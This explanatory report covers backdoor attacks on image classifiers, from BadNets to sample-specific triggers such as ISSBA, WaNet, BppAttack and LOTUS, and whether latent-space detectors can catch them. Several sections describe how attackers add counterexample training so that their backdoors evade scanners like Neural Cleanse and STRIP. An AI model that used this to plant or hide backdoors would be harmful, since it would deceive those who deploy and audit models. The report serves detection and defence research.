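# Sample-Specific Backdoor Attacks and Their Detection Through Shared Latent Features

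## What a backdoor is and what a class-level detector looks for

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year programme on backdoors at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. One of its examples is a network intrusion detector. An attacker who tampers with the detector's training data can later get malicious traffic past it by adding the trigger, even though the detector passes its normal tests.

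Attackers can also edit a model's weights or architecture directly. Reese and colleagues describe tampering with the training data as the most common method in the attack literature. Most of that literature concerns image classifiers, so this explanation starts with one.

### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

The standard example is the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In the version that later papers usually describe, the attacker picks a target class, the label that triggered inputs should receive. The attacker then takes a small random portion of the training images from other classes, stamps a white square in the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to the target class. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the square as three pixels by three. Training then runs as usual. The stamped and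 relabelled images are the poisoned samples, and the square is a fixed trigger, meaning it is the same on every input.

Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels, rather than a white square, as the trigger on handwritten digits. On street signs, they used stickers about the size of a Post-it note, one of them a plain yellow square. They also added poisoned copies to the training set and left the originals in place. Neither difference changes how the backdoor works.

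Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the labels. Suppose the target class is "cat" and a picture of a truck stamped with the square is labeled "cat". Nothing about the truck predicts that label, and thousands of clean truck pictures are labeled "truck". But the square predicts "cat" in every image where it appears. An easy way for training to fit the poisoned samples is therefore to give the square enough influence to override the rest of the picture. Clean images don't contain the square, so this barely reduces the model's accuracy on them.

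The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Benign accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants high benign accuracy as well as a high ASR, because a buyer would reject a model that performs badly on ordinary data.

Gu and colleagues built backdoored models that stayed accurate on clean images and misclassified triggered ones. They trained a digit classifier for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. A user who checks such a model on held-out validation data finds nothing wrong, because that data contains no triggers. The street-sign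 models classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### How much of the target class is poisoned

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set. It understates the poisoned share of the target class, where all the poisoned samples end up.

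The training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 images in ten equal classes. At a 1% poisoning rate, an attacker relabels 500 images from other classes as the target class. The target class then has 5,000 correctly labeled images and 500 poisoned ones, so 9.1% of its images are poisoned.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples | Size of the target class | Poisoned share of the target class |
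|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 150 | 5,150 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33.3% |

In general, with K equal classes and a poisoning rate of ρ, the poisoned share of the target class is Kρ / (1 + Kρ), so the number of classes matters as much as the rate. If the same 50,000 images were split into 100 classes of 500, a 1% poisoning rate would leave half of the target class poisoned, and a detector could no longer rely on the assumption that poisoned samples are a minority.

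Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Some papers give the rate as a share of one class instead of the whole training set, which can be confusing. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports 5% and 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, meaning 250 and 500 images measured against one class of 5,000. Its 10% attack is about the same as the 1% row above.

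A lower poisoning rate makes the poisoned samples harder to find, but it can also weaken the backdoor. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes this as a trade-off between attack success and detectability, and notes that methods for cleaning a training set work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large fraction of it.

### What happens inside the network

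A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a non-linear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are called activations. The latent representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces in one hidden layer, usually the last before the output. In Gu and colleagues' digit classifier, this vector has 512 entries, which the output layer uses to compute ten class probabilities.

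Two pictures of cats can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar latent representations, because a network learns to keep the information that helps it classify and discard the rest. Tran and colleagues argue that a classifier will likewise tend to amplify a trigger's signal, since the trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. A statistical test that failed on the raw pixels separated poisoned from clean samples when applied to the network's learned representations. Gu and colleagues found something similar in a street-sign model, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger sticker was present.

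### What the defender has to work with

A defender's checks are limited by what the defender has access to. *DeBackdoor* (2025) sorts detection methods by this access, and three kinds of access cover most methods.

A defender may have the training set, as a company does when it trains its own classifier on images from the web or a contractor. Such a defender can run every training sample through the model, compare the latent representations, and remove suspicious samples before retraining.

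A defender may have only the trained model. Reese and colleagues explain that the IARPA programme concentrated on this case because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Detection methods differ in what else they assume the defender has. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, assume a set of correctly labelled clean samples. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes no data, but still aims to determine whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class the attacker poisoned.

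A defender may instead see inputs as they arrive at a model already in use, and must accept or reject each one. The trigger is present in the suspicious input, which gives this defender an advantage over one who has only the model. But the defender may see only one triggered input, with no others to compare it with.

Detectors that judge individual samples usually give each one a suspicion score, and the standard summary of these scores is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC does not depend on how rare triggered inputs are, it can be high even when most flagged inputs are clean. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves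 of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.99. In the target class at a 0.3% poisoning rate, the same threshold flags about 143 poisoned images and 250 clean ones.

### Detectors that work class by class

A class-level detector computes its evidence separately for each class, either from all the samples with that label or from the model's behaviour towards that label. The term is not standard. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "class-level" for a kind of attack that draws the representations of many inputs towards those of the target class. From here on, this report uses the term only for detectors.

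*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) detects backdoors from training samples. The method collects the last-hidden-layer activations of the training set, sorts them by label, and splits each label's activations into two clusters. This is meant to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, because the network gives them the same label for different reasons. A clean speed-limit sign has the features of a speed-limit sign, while a poisoned stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. In the paper's plots, the poisoned classes formed two visible clumps, and an unpoisoned class shown for comparison did not.

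Neural Cleanse works from the model's behaviour. For each label, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest change that would send inputs from all other classes to that label, a procedure called trigger inversion. They then check whether one label needs a much smaller change than the rest.

Both approaches are well suited to a repeated trigger. For the sample-based kind, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that as the model learns to associate the trigger with the target label, the latent representations of poisoned samples align more with one another than with those of clean samples in the same class. Five hundred small deviations in the same direction are visible in the statistics of the whole class, even when no single sample looks odd. For trigger inversion, if one white square sends any input to the target class, the smallest change that does so can be no larger than the square, which is nine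 pixels in the version above, while an ordinary class should need a far larger change.

It is unclear whether either argument holds when the trigger is not repeated across samples. Li and colleagues claimed that the defences of the time succeeded mostly because every poisoned sample carried the same trigger, so they built an attack with sample-specific triggers, which differ from input to input. Each trigger is a pattern of noise spread over the whole image, too faint to see. A class-level detector that reads latent representations does not compare triggers pixel by pixel, so whether it has anything to find depends on whether triggers that differ in the input also differ inside the network.

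### Sharing and separability

That question has two parts, and answering one does not answer the other. The first, sharing, is whether the latent shifts of different triggered inputs have a component in common, a shared latent feature. The latent shift of a triggered input is its latent representation minus that of the same input without the trigger. The second part, separability, is how far poisoned samples can be told apart in latent space from honest samples with the same label. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues treat the difference between benign and backdoored representations as a fundamental mark of a backdoored model, but they also warn that an attacker can deliberately narrow the gap.

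Different triggers are almost certain to share some effect on the latent representation. In a typical classifier, the output layer gives each class k a score w_k · h + b_k, where h is the latent representation in the last hidden layer and w_k and b_k are the weights and bias for that class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A clean truck scores higher as "truck" than as "cat", so a trigger that changes the prediction to "cat" must shift h in a direction with a positive component along w_cat − w_truck. This holds for every truck on which the attack works, however different the triggers look.

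A clean image of a cat also scores higher as "cat" than as "truck". If the triggers have nothing in common except that they push inputs towards "cat", the latent feature they share is real, but it can't distinguish poisoned samples from clean cat images. To be useful for detection, the shared feature has to include something that clean cat images lack.

Poisoned samples can also be separable from clean ones while sharing little that a detector can use. Poisoned samples from nine different classes might each keep traces of their original class, such as truck or frog, and so differ from the clean cat samples in nine different ways. A test for one common direction might miss them, even though a test that examines samples one by one could flag them.

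For the common-direction case, Tran and colleagues give a condition that guarantees separation. Suppose ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group, honest and poisoned, in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, the main direction of variation in the class reliably tells them apart. In the ten-class example, this requires a gap of about 8σ at a 1% poisoning rate and about 14σ at 0.3%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues say they did not try to tighten the constant, so weaker backdoors may well be detectable too. Still, the condition shows why detection is harder when the class is varied or the poisoned samples are few.

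Poisoned and benign representations can be hard to separate even when the trigger is fixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that they do not separate well on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues, whose attacks on the same dataset included single-pixel triggers, removed most or all of the poisoned images in the runs they report, but this depended on the choice of statistic. The lengths of the representation vectors overlapped heavily between poisoned and benign images.

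Some detectors test each class as a possible backdoor target. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that in these detectors, the target class's score combines the trigger's contribution with that of the class's natural features. A clean class with unusually strong features can score as high as a poisoned one, so a detector may flag a model that has no backdoor.

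NIST cites work showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Detection becomes possible if, for example, the backdoor is assumed to be the strongest feature present. That assumption is at least plausible when every poisoned image has a white square on it. There is much less evidence about triggers that vary. Abad and colleagues found that evaluations of defences rely heavily on simple, visible triggers, and noted only one case with a dynamically generated trigger.

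## Working out what the varying triggers keep constant

Anyone judging whether a class-level detector would catch a sample-specific attack has to start with the trigger, because the attacks that go by that name hold very different things constant. The formal definition comes from the paper behind ISSBA, the invisible attack that Li and colleagues first posted in 2020. Let G(x) be the poisoned version of an image x, and let T(G(x)) be the trigger it contains. The attack is sample-specific if and only if, for every pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ,

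T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)).

In a sample-specific attack, no two poisoned images contain the same trigger. An attack that blends one fixed picture into every image is not sample-specific, even if the picture is too faint to see.

The definition constrains only the input. Two triggers that differ in a single pixel satisfy it, and an attack would still qualify if all its triggers produced exactly the same latent shift.

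Researchers measure the attack success rate on images the model did not train on, so a classifier with a high rate responds to triggers that were not in its training data. Memorising the poisoned samples can't explain this, so the triggers must have something in common that carries over to new images. The details of each attack give a good idea of what it could be.

### Patches that change from image to image

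The simplest varying triggers are random. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) filled a small patch with random pixel values and placed it at a position drawn at random from a short list, four in their experiments. Neither the pixel values nor the position depends on the image. In two other versions, the attacker trains a generator network together with the classifier to turn random noise into patches. In one of these, the generator also takes the target class as an input, so the attacker can use the same position to target several classes.

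The generator's patches for handwritten digits at first looked nearly identical, because nothing in its training rewarded variety. Salem and colleagues had to add randomness to the network to make the patches differ. All versions reached an attack success rate of about 100%, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed close to the 92.4% of an unpoisoned model.

These triggers vary, but each is a small patch of odd-looking pixels in one of a few places. Each patch works on any image, so the classifier doesn't have to detect whether the patch matches the image.

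Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, set out to remove that universality. Their generator makes a pattern from each image. They required that patterns for different images differ, and differ more when the images differ more. They also required that a pattern made for one image fail on every other. This last requirement concerns the classifier's behaviour, so it goes well beyond the ISSBA definition.

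Training mixes three modes:

- In clean mode, an unaltered image keeps its true label.
- In attack mode, an image carrying its own pattern gets the target label.
- In cross-trigger mode, an image carrying a pattern made for a different image keeps its true label.

On CIFAR-10, the trained classifier gave the target label to 99.32% of images carrying their own pattern and correctly classified 88.16% of images carrying another image's pattern. When Nguyen and Tran left out the cross-trigger mode, the second figure dropped to about 10%, because a pattern made for one image now worked on the others. Neural Cleanse then flagged the model with an anomaly index of 9.43, well above the threshold of 2.

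The generator still made a different pattern for each image, but training did not require the classifier to distinguish between them, and it seems to have learned whatever the patterns shared. Varying the triggers did not by itself make the backdoor depend on their differences.

With the cross-trigger mode switched on, the constant is a relation: the pattern fits the image. The classifier has to work out that fit somewhere in its layers, and the result of the check could itself be a shared latent feature. It doesn't seem to depend on fine detail. Cutting each colour channel to a single bit reduced clean accuracy from 94.65% to 22.87%, while the ASR only fell from 99.32% to 89.94%. (These figures don't rule out that badly degraded images drift towards the target class on their own.)

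### One message or one rule for every image

ISSBA hides the same short text string in every poisoned image. It uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network writes the string into the image as faint noise, and a decoder network learns to read it back. The noise depends on the image, so the same string produces different noise in each one. The attacker only has to alter training data.

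The decoder is a neural network that maps all the different noise patterns to one output, so a network can compute a feature they share. The victim's classifier may or may not compute a similar feature, since it isn't trained to read the string.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) keeps a geometric rule constant. It applies the same smooth field of tiny displacements to every image, as if each were printed on the same slightly stretched rubber sheet. The resulting pixel changes depend on the content, because shifting a patch of blank sky hardly alters its pixels, while shifting the edge of a road sign alters them more.

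Ordinary poisoning with warped images gave a high ASR, but Nguyen and Tran found that the classifiers had learned the pixel-level artefacts that warping leaves behind rather than the warp itself. Neural Cleanse could set off the backdoor with a few scattered points. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode" to training, in which images warped by other fields keep their true labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier had an ASR of 99.55% and correctly classified 93.55% of images warped by other fields. The backdoor also had an ASR of 96% on 50 images shown on a screen and photographed with a phone.

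However, a constant rule does not guarantee that clean and poisoned images can be separated. Nguyen and Tran compared 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images along the main direction of variation in latent space, as Tran and colleagues' spectral-signature method does, and the two groups overlapped completely. This comparison covered only one direction, so the groups could still differ along others.

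*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses colour quantization, which reduces the number of levels in each colour channel, by default from the usual 256 to 32. The attack spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that no bands appear. People who tried to sort triggered traffic signs from clean ones got 49.4% wrong, about the same as guessing, compared with 30.9% for WaNet.

Here the pixel changes vary with the original colours, but every triggered image has at most 32 levels per channel. A defender could spot this by counting the levels, without looking inside the network, provided nobody had resized or recompressed the image. A detector that compares pixel changes across images would miss it.

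Wang and colleagues found that classifiers had difficulty learning such a small change through standard training. To make the classifier rely on the quantization alone, their attacker controls the training process and adds counterexamples, which are images with other small perturbations that would push them towards the target class. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.91%.

Style can also serve as a trigger. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack, called DFST, that uses a trained generative network to make any image look as if it was taken at sunset. The paper's definition of this type of attack requires only that the difference between the triggered image and the original not be constant.

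After the first round of poisoning, the classifier responded to something much simpler than a sunset, since a plain filter that made images purplish caused the same misclassification. Cheng and colleagues therefore generated images with the shortcut, labeled them correctly and retrained the model, repeating this until they could find no more simple shortcuts. With each round, fewer neurons reacted strongly to the trigger, especially in the early layers.

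So in three attacks the classifier first learned a simpler constant than the one the attacker intended, and the attacker had to train the classifier not to rely on it. The published versions all assume the attacker controls training. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset has a harder time forcing the classifier to use the more complicated rule. It may still be possible, because WaNet's counterexamples are extra images with correct labels, which someone who supplies the data could include.

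### Objects and attributes fitted to the scene

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a visible trigger instead of an invisible one. The trigger (VSSC) is an ordinary object, such as a red flower. A language model proposes an object that suits the dataset, an image-editing model adds it to each image in a way that looks natural, and a vision-language model checks the result. The flower's size, angle and lighting vary, but the kind of object stays the same. The attacker only needs to poison data, and can later activate the backdoor by putting a real flower in front of a camera.

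A shared latent feature is probably most plausible for this family, because image classifiers are built to recognise objects in varying poses. But a red flower can also appear in clean images, and if many clean images in the target class contain one, the shared feature will do little to separate poisoned samples from the rest.

The attribute attack in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) works similarly. Its trigger is a purple high-top hairstyle for faces and an oil-painting style for other photographs. It is also a clean-label attack, meaning the attacker alters only images already in the target class and leaves their labels alone, so someone checking labels against pictures finds nothing wrong.

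With 80% of the target class poisoned, the ASR ranged from 59.28% to 80.60%, depending on the dataset and network. Clean-label versions of WaNet and ISSBA never exceeded 14.45% in the same comparison.

With clean labels, poisoned images have no leftover features from another class, which activation clustering depends on to detect them. A poisoned face in this attack is the target person with different hair. Since four in five images of that person are poisoned, a method that looks for an unusual minority would flag the clean images instead.

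### Triggers tied to a class or part of a class

Some triggers work only on images from one source class. For example, a patch might make a model classify birds as trucks but have no effect on cats. A source-specific trigger like this can still be identical in every image.

In *LOTUS*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues go further and split the source class into subgroups, each with its own trigger. The subgroups can follow a visible attribute, such as bird species, or clusters that an algorithm finds and people can't easily interpret. The experiments used four subgroups, with single-coloured polygons as triggers.

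After simple poisoning, a polygon from the wrong subgroup still triggered the backdoor 97.86% of the time in one CIFAR-10 test. Cheng and colleagues then trained the classifier on images with wrong polygons, and on images with a right and a wrong polygon together, all with their true labels. After this training, single wrong polygons worked 14.15% of the time and combinations 0.02%, while the right polygon alone still worked on 91.40% of images.

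LOTUS isn't sample-specific by the ISSBA definition, since two birds in the same subgroup carry the same polygon. It evades detection because defenders search for one change that converts a mixed set of images, and no such change exists, even for a mixed set of birds. A defender who had the poisoned training set would instead have four fixed triggers to find, and all the poisoned samples would come from a single class.

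| Family | What varies | What stays constant | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | Pixel values and position | Patch size and a short list of positions | Training data for the basic version; usually control of training for the generator versions |
| Input-aware patterns | The pattern made for each image | The match between pattern and image | Control of training |
| Hidden string (ISSBA) | Faint noise over the whole image | The string and the encoder | Training data |
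| Warping (WaNet) | Pixel changes | The displacement field | Control of training |
| Colour quantization (BppAttack) | Pixel changes | The reduced set of colour levels | Control of training |
| Style transfer (DFST) | Pixel changes | The style, or a simpler part of it such as a tint | Control of training |
| Fitted object (VSSC) | Size, angle, lighting and place | The kind of object | Training data |
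| Attribute with clean labels | How the attribute appears in each image | The hairstyle or painting style | Training data, with labels unchanged |
| Subgroup triggers (LOTUS) | The polygon, by subgroup | The polygon within each subgroup, and the source class | Control of training |

### Whether WaNet counts as sample-specific

Researchers disagree about whether WaNet is sample-specific, mostly without giving reasons. The attribute-trigger paper by Li and colleagues calls it sample-specific, and the papers on LOTUS and VSSC group it with sample-specific attacks. But the BppAttack paper omits WaNet from its list of attacks with input-dependent triggers. Nguyen and Tran, who introduced WaNet, write of "a fixed warping field" that generates all the triggered images.

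Whether WaNet counts as sample-specific depends on what T means in the formal definition. WaNet qualifies if T is the difference in pixels, but not if T is the displacement field. By the same reasoning, however, ISSBA would fail its own definition, because its hidden string never changes. Both attacks have varying triggers for a detector that compares pixels. For a detector that uses latent representations, the "sample-specific" label is of little help, and it is more useful to ask what the classifier learned to respond to.

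### The ISSBA experiment

Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 500 training images and 50 test images per class. They poisoned 10% of the 100,000 training images and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. The ASR was 99.5%, compared with 99.7% when the trigger was a fixed white square with a cross in it. Benign accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a model trained on clean data.

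Because the dataset has so many classes, an ordinary-sounding poisoning rate left the target class around 95% poisoned, with about 10,000 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. Li and colleagues also report an ASR above 95% at a 2% poisoning rate, where poisoned images would still outnumber clean ones in the target class by about four to one.

This affects how to interpret their test of spectral signatures, the only latent-space detector they tried. The method gives each sample an outlier score, which measures how far it lies from the average along the main direction of variation. They scored 50 clean and 50 poisoned images, and the clean ones had unexpectedly large scores. They took this as evidence that the attack resists the method.

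This result shows that the score failed, but it is weak evidence about separability, because the score could fail even if the two groups were far apart in latent space. If the average and the main direction came from those 100 images, the average would lie midway between the groups, and both would get similar scores even if they were perfectly separated. If the average and the main direction came from the poisoned target class instead, the average would lie among the poisoned majority and the clean images would be the outliers, which is the pattern the researchers saw.

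Another of their tests is more informative about what the classifier learned. They added the noise made for one image to a different image. On ImageNet the ASR fell to 23.3%, but on a dataset of faces it stayed at 98.1%. The researchers suggest that faces are similar enough for the trigger to carry over. The face triggers satisfied the formal definition even though they were almost completely interchangeable.

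They also added triggers to images of pure random noise, and the ASR was 99.9% or more. This would suggest that the backdoor hardly depends on the picture if the same noise images were rarely classified as the target class without triggers, but they give no figure for that. A classifier that saw over 10% of its training images labelled with the target class might well default to that class on unfamiliar images.

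Later results for ISSBA were much weaker than the original ASR of above 95% on ImageNet at a 2% poisoning rate. The attribute-trigger paper, whose lead author Yiming Li also co-wrote the ISSBA paper, measured an ASR below 2% on 100 ImageNet classes at a 0.8% poisoning rate and about 9% on faces at 4%. The later experiments used only 400 and 320 poisoned images, compared with 2,000 in the original, which may explain why ASR was lower even at the 4% rate. Image size may also have contributed, since the later images were 128 pixels a side instead of 224.

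In the same paper, Li and colleagues directly compared varying triggers with fixed ones. They took the pixel change from a single ISSBA image and used it as a fixed trigger on every image, then did the same for WaNet. The fixed versions had a higher ASR at every poisoning rate, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. A theorem in the paper also supports this result, though it treats the network as a simpler kind of model and assumes that triggers are added to the image, which isn't how warping works.

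An attacker who varies the trigger apparently needs more poisoned samples. The larger number usually makes them easier for a defender to find, unless they become the majority of their class.

### Which older defences need a fixed trigger

The ISSBA paper's claim about the defences of its time covers four kinds, and they rely on a fixed trigger in quite different ways.

Li and colleagues use "trigger synthesis" to mean trigger inversion, as in Neural Cleanse. They argue that the pattern it finds is valid only if the real trigger is the same on every image. This argument concerns the input, and even there it isn't quite right. The search only has to find a pattern that works on many images, and the face experiment shows that triggers that vary from image to image can do that.

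In another test, on faces with a different network, VGG-16, ISSBA had a higher anomaly index than either fixed-trigger attack. The researchers still counted this as resistance because the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered looked meaningless. But a defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor can use the index without understanding the pattern.

Saliency-map defences identify the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction, then look for a region that recurs across images. They need the trigger to be compact and stay in one place. This requirement, too, concerns only the input, and a fixed trigger spread faintly over the whole image would also be hard for them to detect.

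*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives by blending the image with many others and measuring how much the predictions vary, using entropy. A clean handwritten 8 blended with other digits gets many different labels, but an 8 carrying the trigger keeps getting the attacker's label because the trigger overrides whatever is mixed in. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall.

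Gao and colleagues say they designed STRIP for triggers that work on any input, but it specifically needs triggers that survive blending. WaNet applies the same warping rule to every image, yet it evades STRIP because blending in another image disrupts the warp. A varying patch that works on any background should be easier to detect, but Salem and colleagues report that their random patches also evaded STRIP.

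Of the four defences, only pruning relies on an assumption about the inside of the network. It removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, assuming that these neurons encode the backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that a few dedicated neurons are enough to encode a fixed trigger, while varying triggers need more. Their results fit this explanation. With 20% of neurons pruned, the ASR of a fixed blended trigger fell below 10%, while ISSBA's stayed above 95%.

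But a backdoor that survives pruning can still have a shared latent feature. The feature might be a direction in latent space that involves many neurons, most of which also respond to clean images. Pruning would leave it in place, and a detector that examines combinations of neurons could find it. So the argument gives good reasons to distrust methods that look for a repeated patch or a handful of dedicated neurons, but it doesn't settle whether latent-space detectors work.

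### The attacks as test cases

These attacks date from 2020 to 2024, and by 2025 and 2026 they were mainly used to test new detectors. Abad and colleagues found that test coverage of them remains patchy. Any results a paper reports on "sample-specific attacks" depend heavily on which ones it tested.

In the LOTUS paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse and two other model scanners flagged the random patches, ISSBA and DFST, but missed WaNet, the input-aware attack and LOTUS. All three missed attacks train on images with the wrong trigger and the right label, which stops the classifier from responding to triggers that are close but wrong. DFST doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its retraining also uses correctly labelled counterexamples and its original paper reported that it evaded two of the same scanners. A fourth scanner, FeatRE, which searches in the network's feature space,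 caught WaNet and the input-aware attack but not LOTUS.

The settings matter as much as the choice of attack. The attribute-trigger paper used WaNet without its noise mode, so a detector tested on that version may be finding the pixel artefacts instead of the warp. The ASR is also worth checking first. If ISSBA succeeds on fewer than 2% of triggered images, the model has hardly any backdoor to detect, so a low detection score shows very little about the detector.

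## Measuring whether triggered inputs share a latent shift

Triggers that look nothing alike can have the same effect inside a network. A researcher who has the model and the trigger can check this by running each test image through the network with and without the trigger, then comparing the resulting shifts in latent features across images. Any attack that works makes these shifts agree to some extent, and that level of agreement does not help detect the attack.

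### Why some sharing is unavoidable

The output layer scores class k as w_k · h + b_k, so any trigger that turns a truck into a "cat" has to push the latent representation h along w_cat − w_truck. How hard it has to push depends on the image. Take a clean image x of class y, and let t be the target class. The clean margin m(x) is the lead that y has over t:

m(x) = (w_y − w_t) · h(x) + b_y − b_t

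The margin is positive if the model classifies the clean image correctly. The trigger adds the latent shift d(x) to h(x), so t overtakes y only if

(w_t − w_y) · d(x) > m(x) > 0.

(The target also has to outscore the remaining classes, which adds similar conditions.)

For a truck, the part of the shift along w_cat − w_truck must have length at least m(x) / ‖w_cat − w_truck‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The inequality does not constrain the rest of the shift.

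Frog images must shift along w_cat − w_frog instead, a related but different direction. If all the weight vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them, the two directions are 60° apart. Shifts from one source class are therefore forced to agree more than shifts pooled from several classes.

This forced agreement has two limits as evidence of a backdoor. The first is that clean images of the target class lie in the same direction. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues tested this in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*. For each source class, they compared two vectors that start at the class's mean activation, one ending at the mean of its poisoned images and the other at the mean of clean target-class images. In the last block of a PreActResNet18, a variant of the ResNet-18 classifier, the two vectors were well aligned, so the trigger was moving images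 roughly towards the clean target-class images.

The other limit comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small perturbation computed to make a model misclassify them. They also exist for models with no backdoor, and a perturbation that makes a model classify a truck as a cat has to satisfy the same inequality. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) aimed such perturbations at the target class of backdoored CIFAR-10 models. With each pixel value allowed to change by at most 8 out of 255, the perturbations succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for models backdoored with BadNets, WaNet or Blend, an attack that faintly blends one fixed picture into every image. For the input-aware attack, they succeeded on only 22% of images, but this rose to 94% with a limit of 32.

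Abad and colleagues conclude that many "alternative triggers" lead to the same backdoor region, and that a trigger can be unique in pixels without being unique in latent space. The second conclusion is sound, and the inequality already implies a weak form of it. The first is harder to accept, because their theory defines the backdoor region as everything the model classifies as the target, including clean images of that class. They also tested only the original triggers on clean models, so it's unclear how many of the alternative triggers would have worked without a backdoor. They recognise that a high success rate alone doesn't settle this, and ran a second search that steers images along the measured direction of the real trigger. But that direction includes the shift towards the target class that every successful perturbation needs.

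### A ratio for how far the shifts agree

One simple way to measure agreement is to divide the squared length of the mean shift by the mean squared length of the individual shifts:

A = ‖mean of d(x)‖² / mean of ‖d(x)‖²

This alignment ratio is an illustration, not an established metric. It is 1 if all the shifts are identical and 0 if they cancel out. Two examples in three dimensions show how it behaves.

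| Shifts | Mean shift | Its squared length | Mean squared length | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 1), (3, 0, −1) | (3, 0, 0) | 9 | 10.33 | 0.87 |
| (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |

Subtracting the mean shift from every shift leaves a fraction 1 − A of the mean squared length. This fraction is 13% for the first set and 67% for the second, so one common vector accounts for most of the mean squared length in the first set but only about a third in the second.

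Suppose that w_t − w_y is (1, 1, 1). All six shifts then raise the target's score relative to the true class by between 2 and 4, so any of them would flip an image with a margin below 2. The three shifts in the second set are at right angles to one another, and their mean points exactly along w_t − w_y. They share only a positive component in that direction, which any successful attack needs.

A also depends on the number of samples. If n shifts have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, A is 1/n, which explains the earlier 0.33. With 100 such shifts, A would be 0.01. Averaging the products d(x) · d(x′) only over pairs of different images, then dividing by the mean squared length as before, removes this effect. The first set then scores 0.81 and the second scores 0.

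A high ratio does not guarantee that triggered images can be detected. Suppose ten clean classes form tight clusters, all equally far apart, and every triggered image lands exactly in the cat cluster. All the shifts from one source class are identical, so A is 1 within each class. Across the nine source classes, the shifts have equal lengths and are 60° apart, which gives A = 0.56 if each class contributes equally. Yet no detector using only that layer could tell the triggered images from clean cat images.

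### Three measures of separability

Measuring separability requires comparing triggered samples with clean ones. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures of the traces a backdoor leaves in latent space.

The silhouette score treats clean and poisoned samples as two groups. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The sample's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette is the average over all samples. A value near 1 means the groups are far apart compared with their spread, and a value near 0 means they overlap. If samples are twice as far from the other group as from their own, the score is 0.5.

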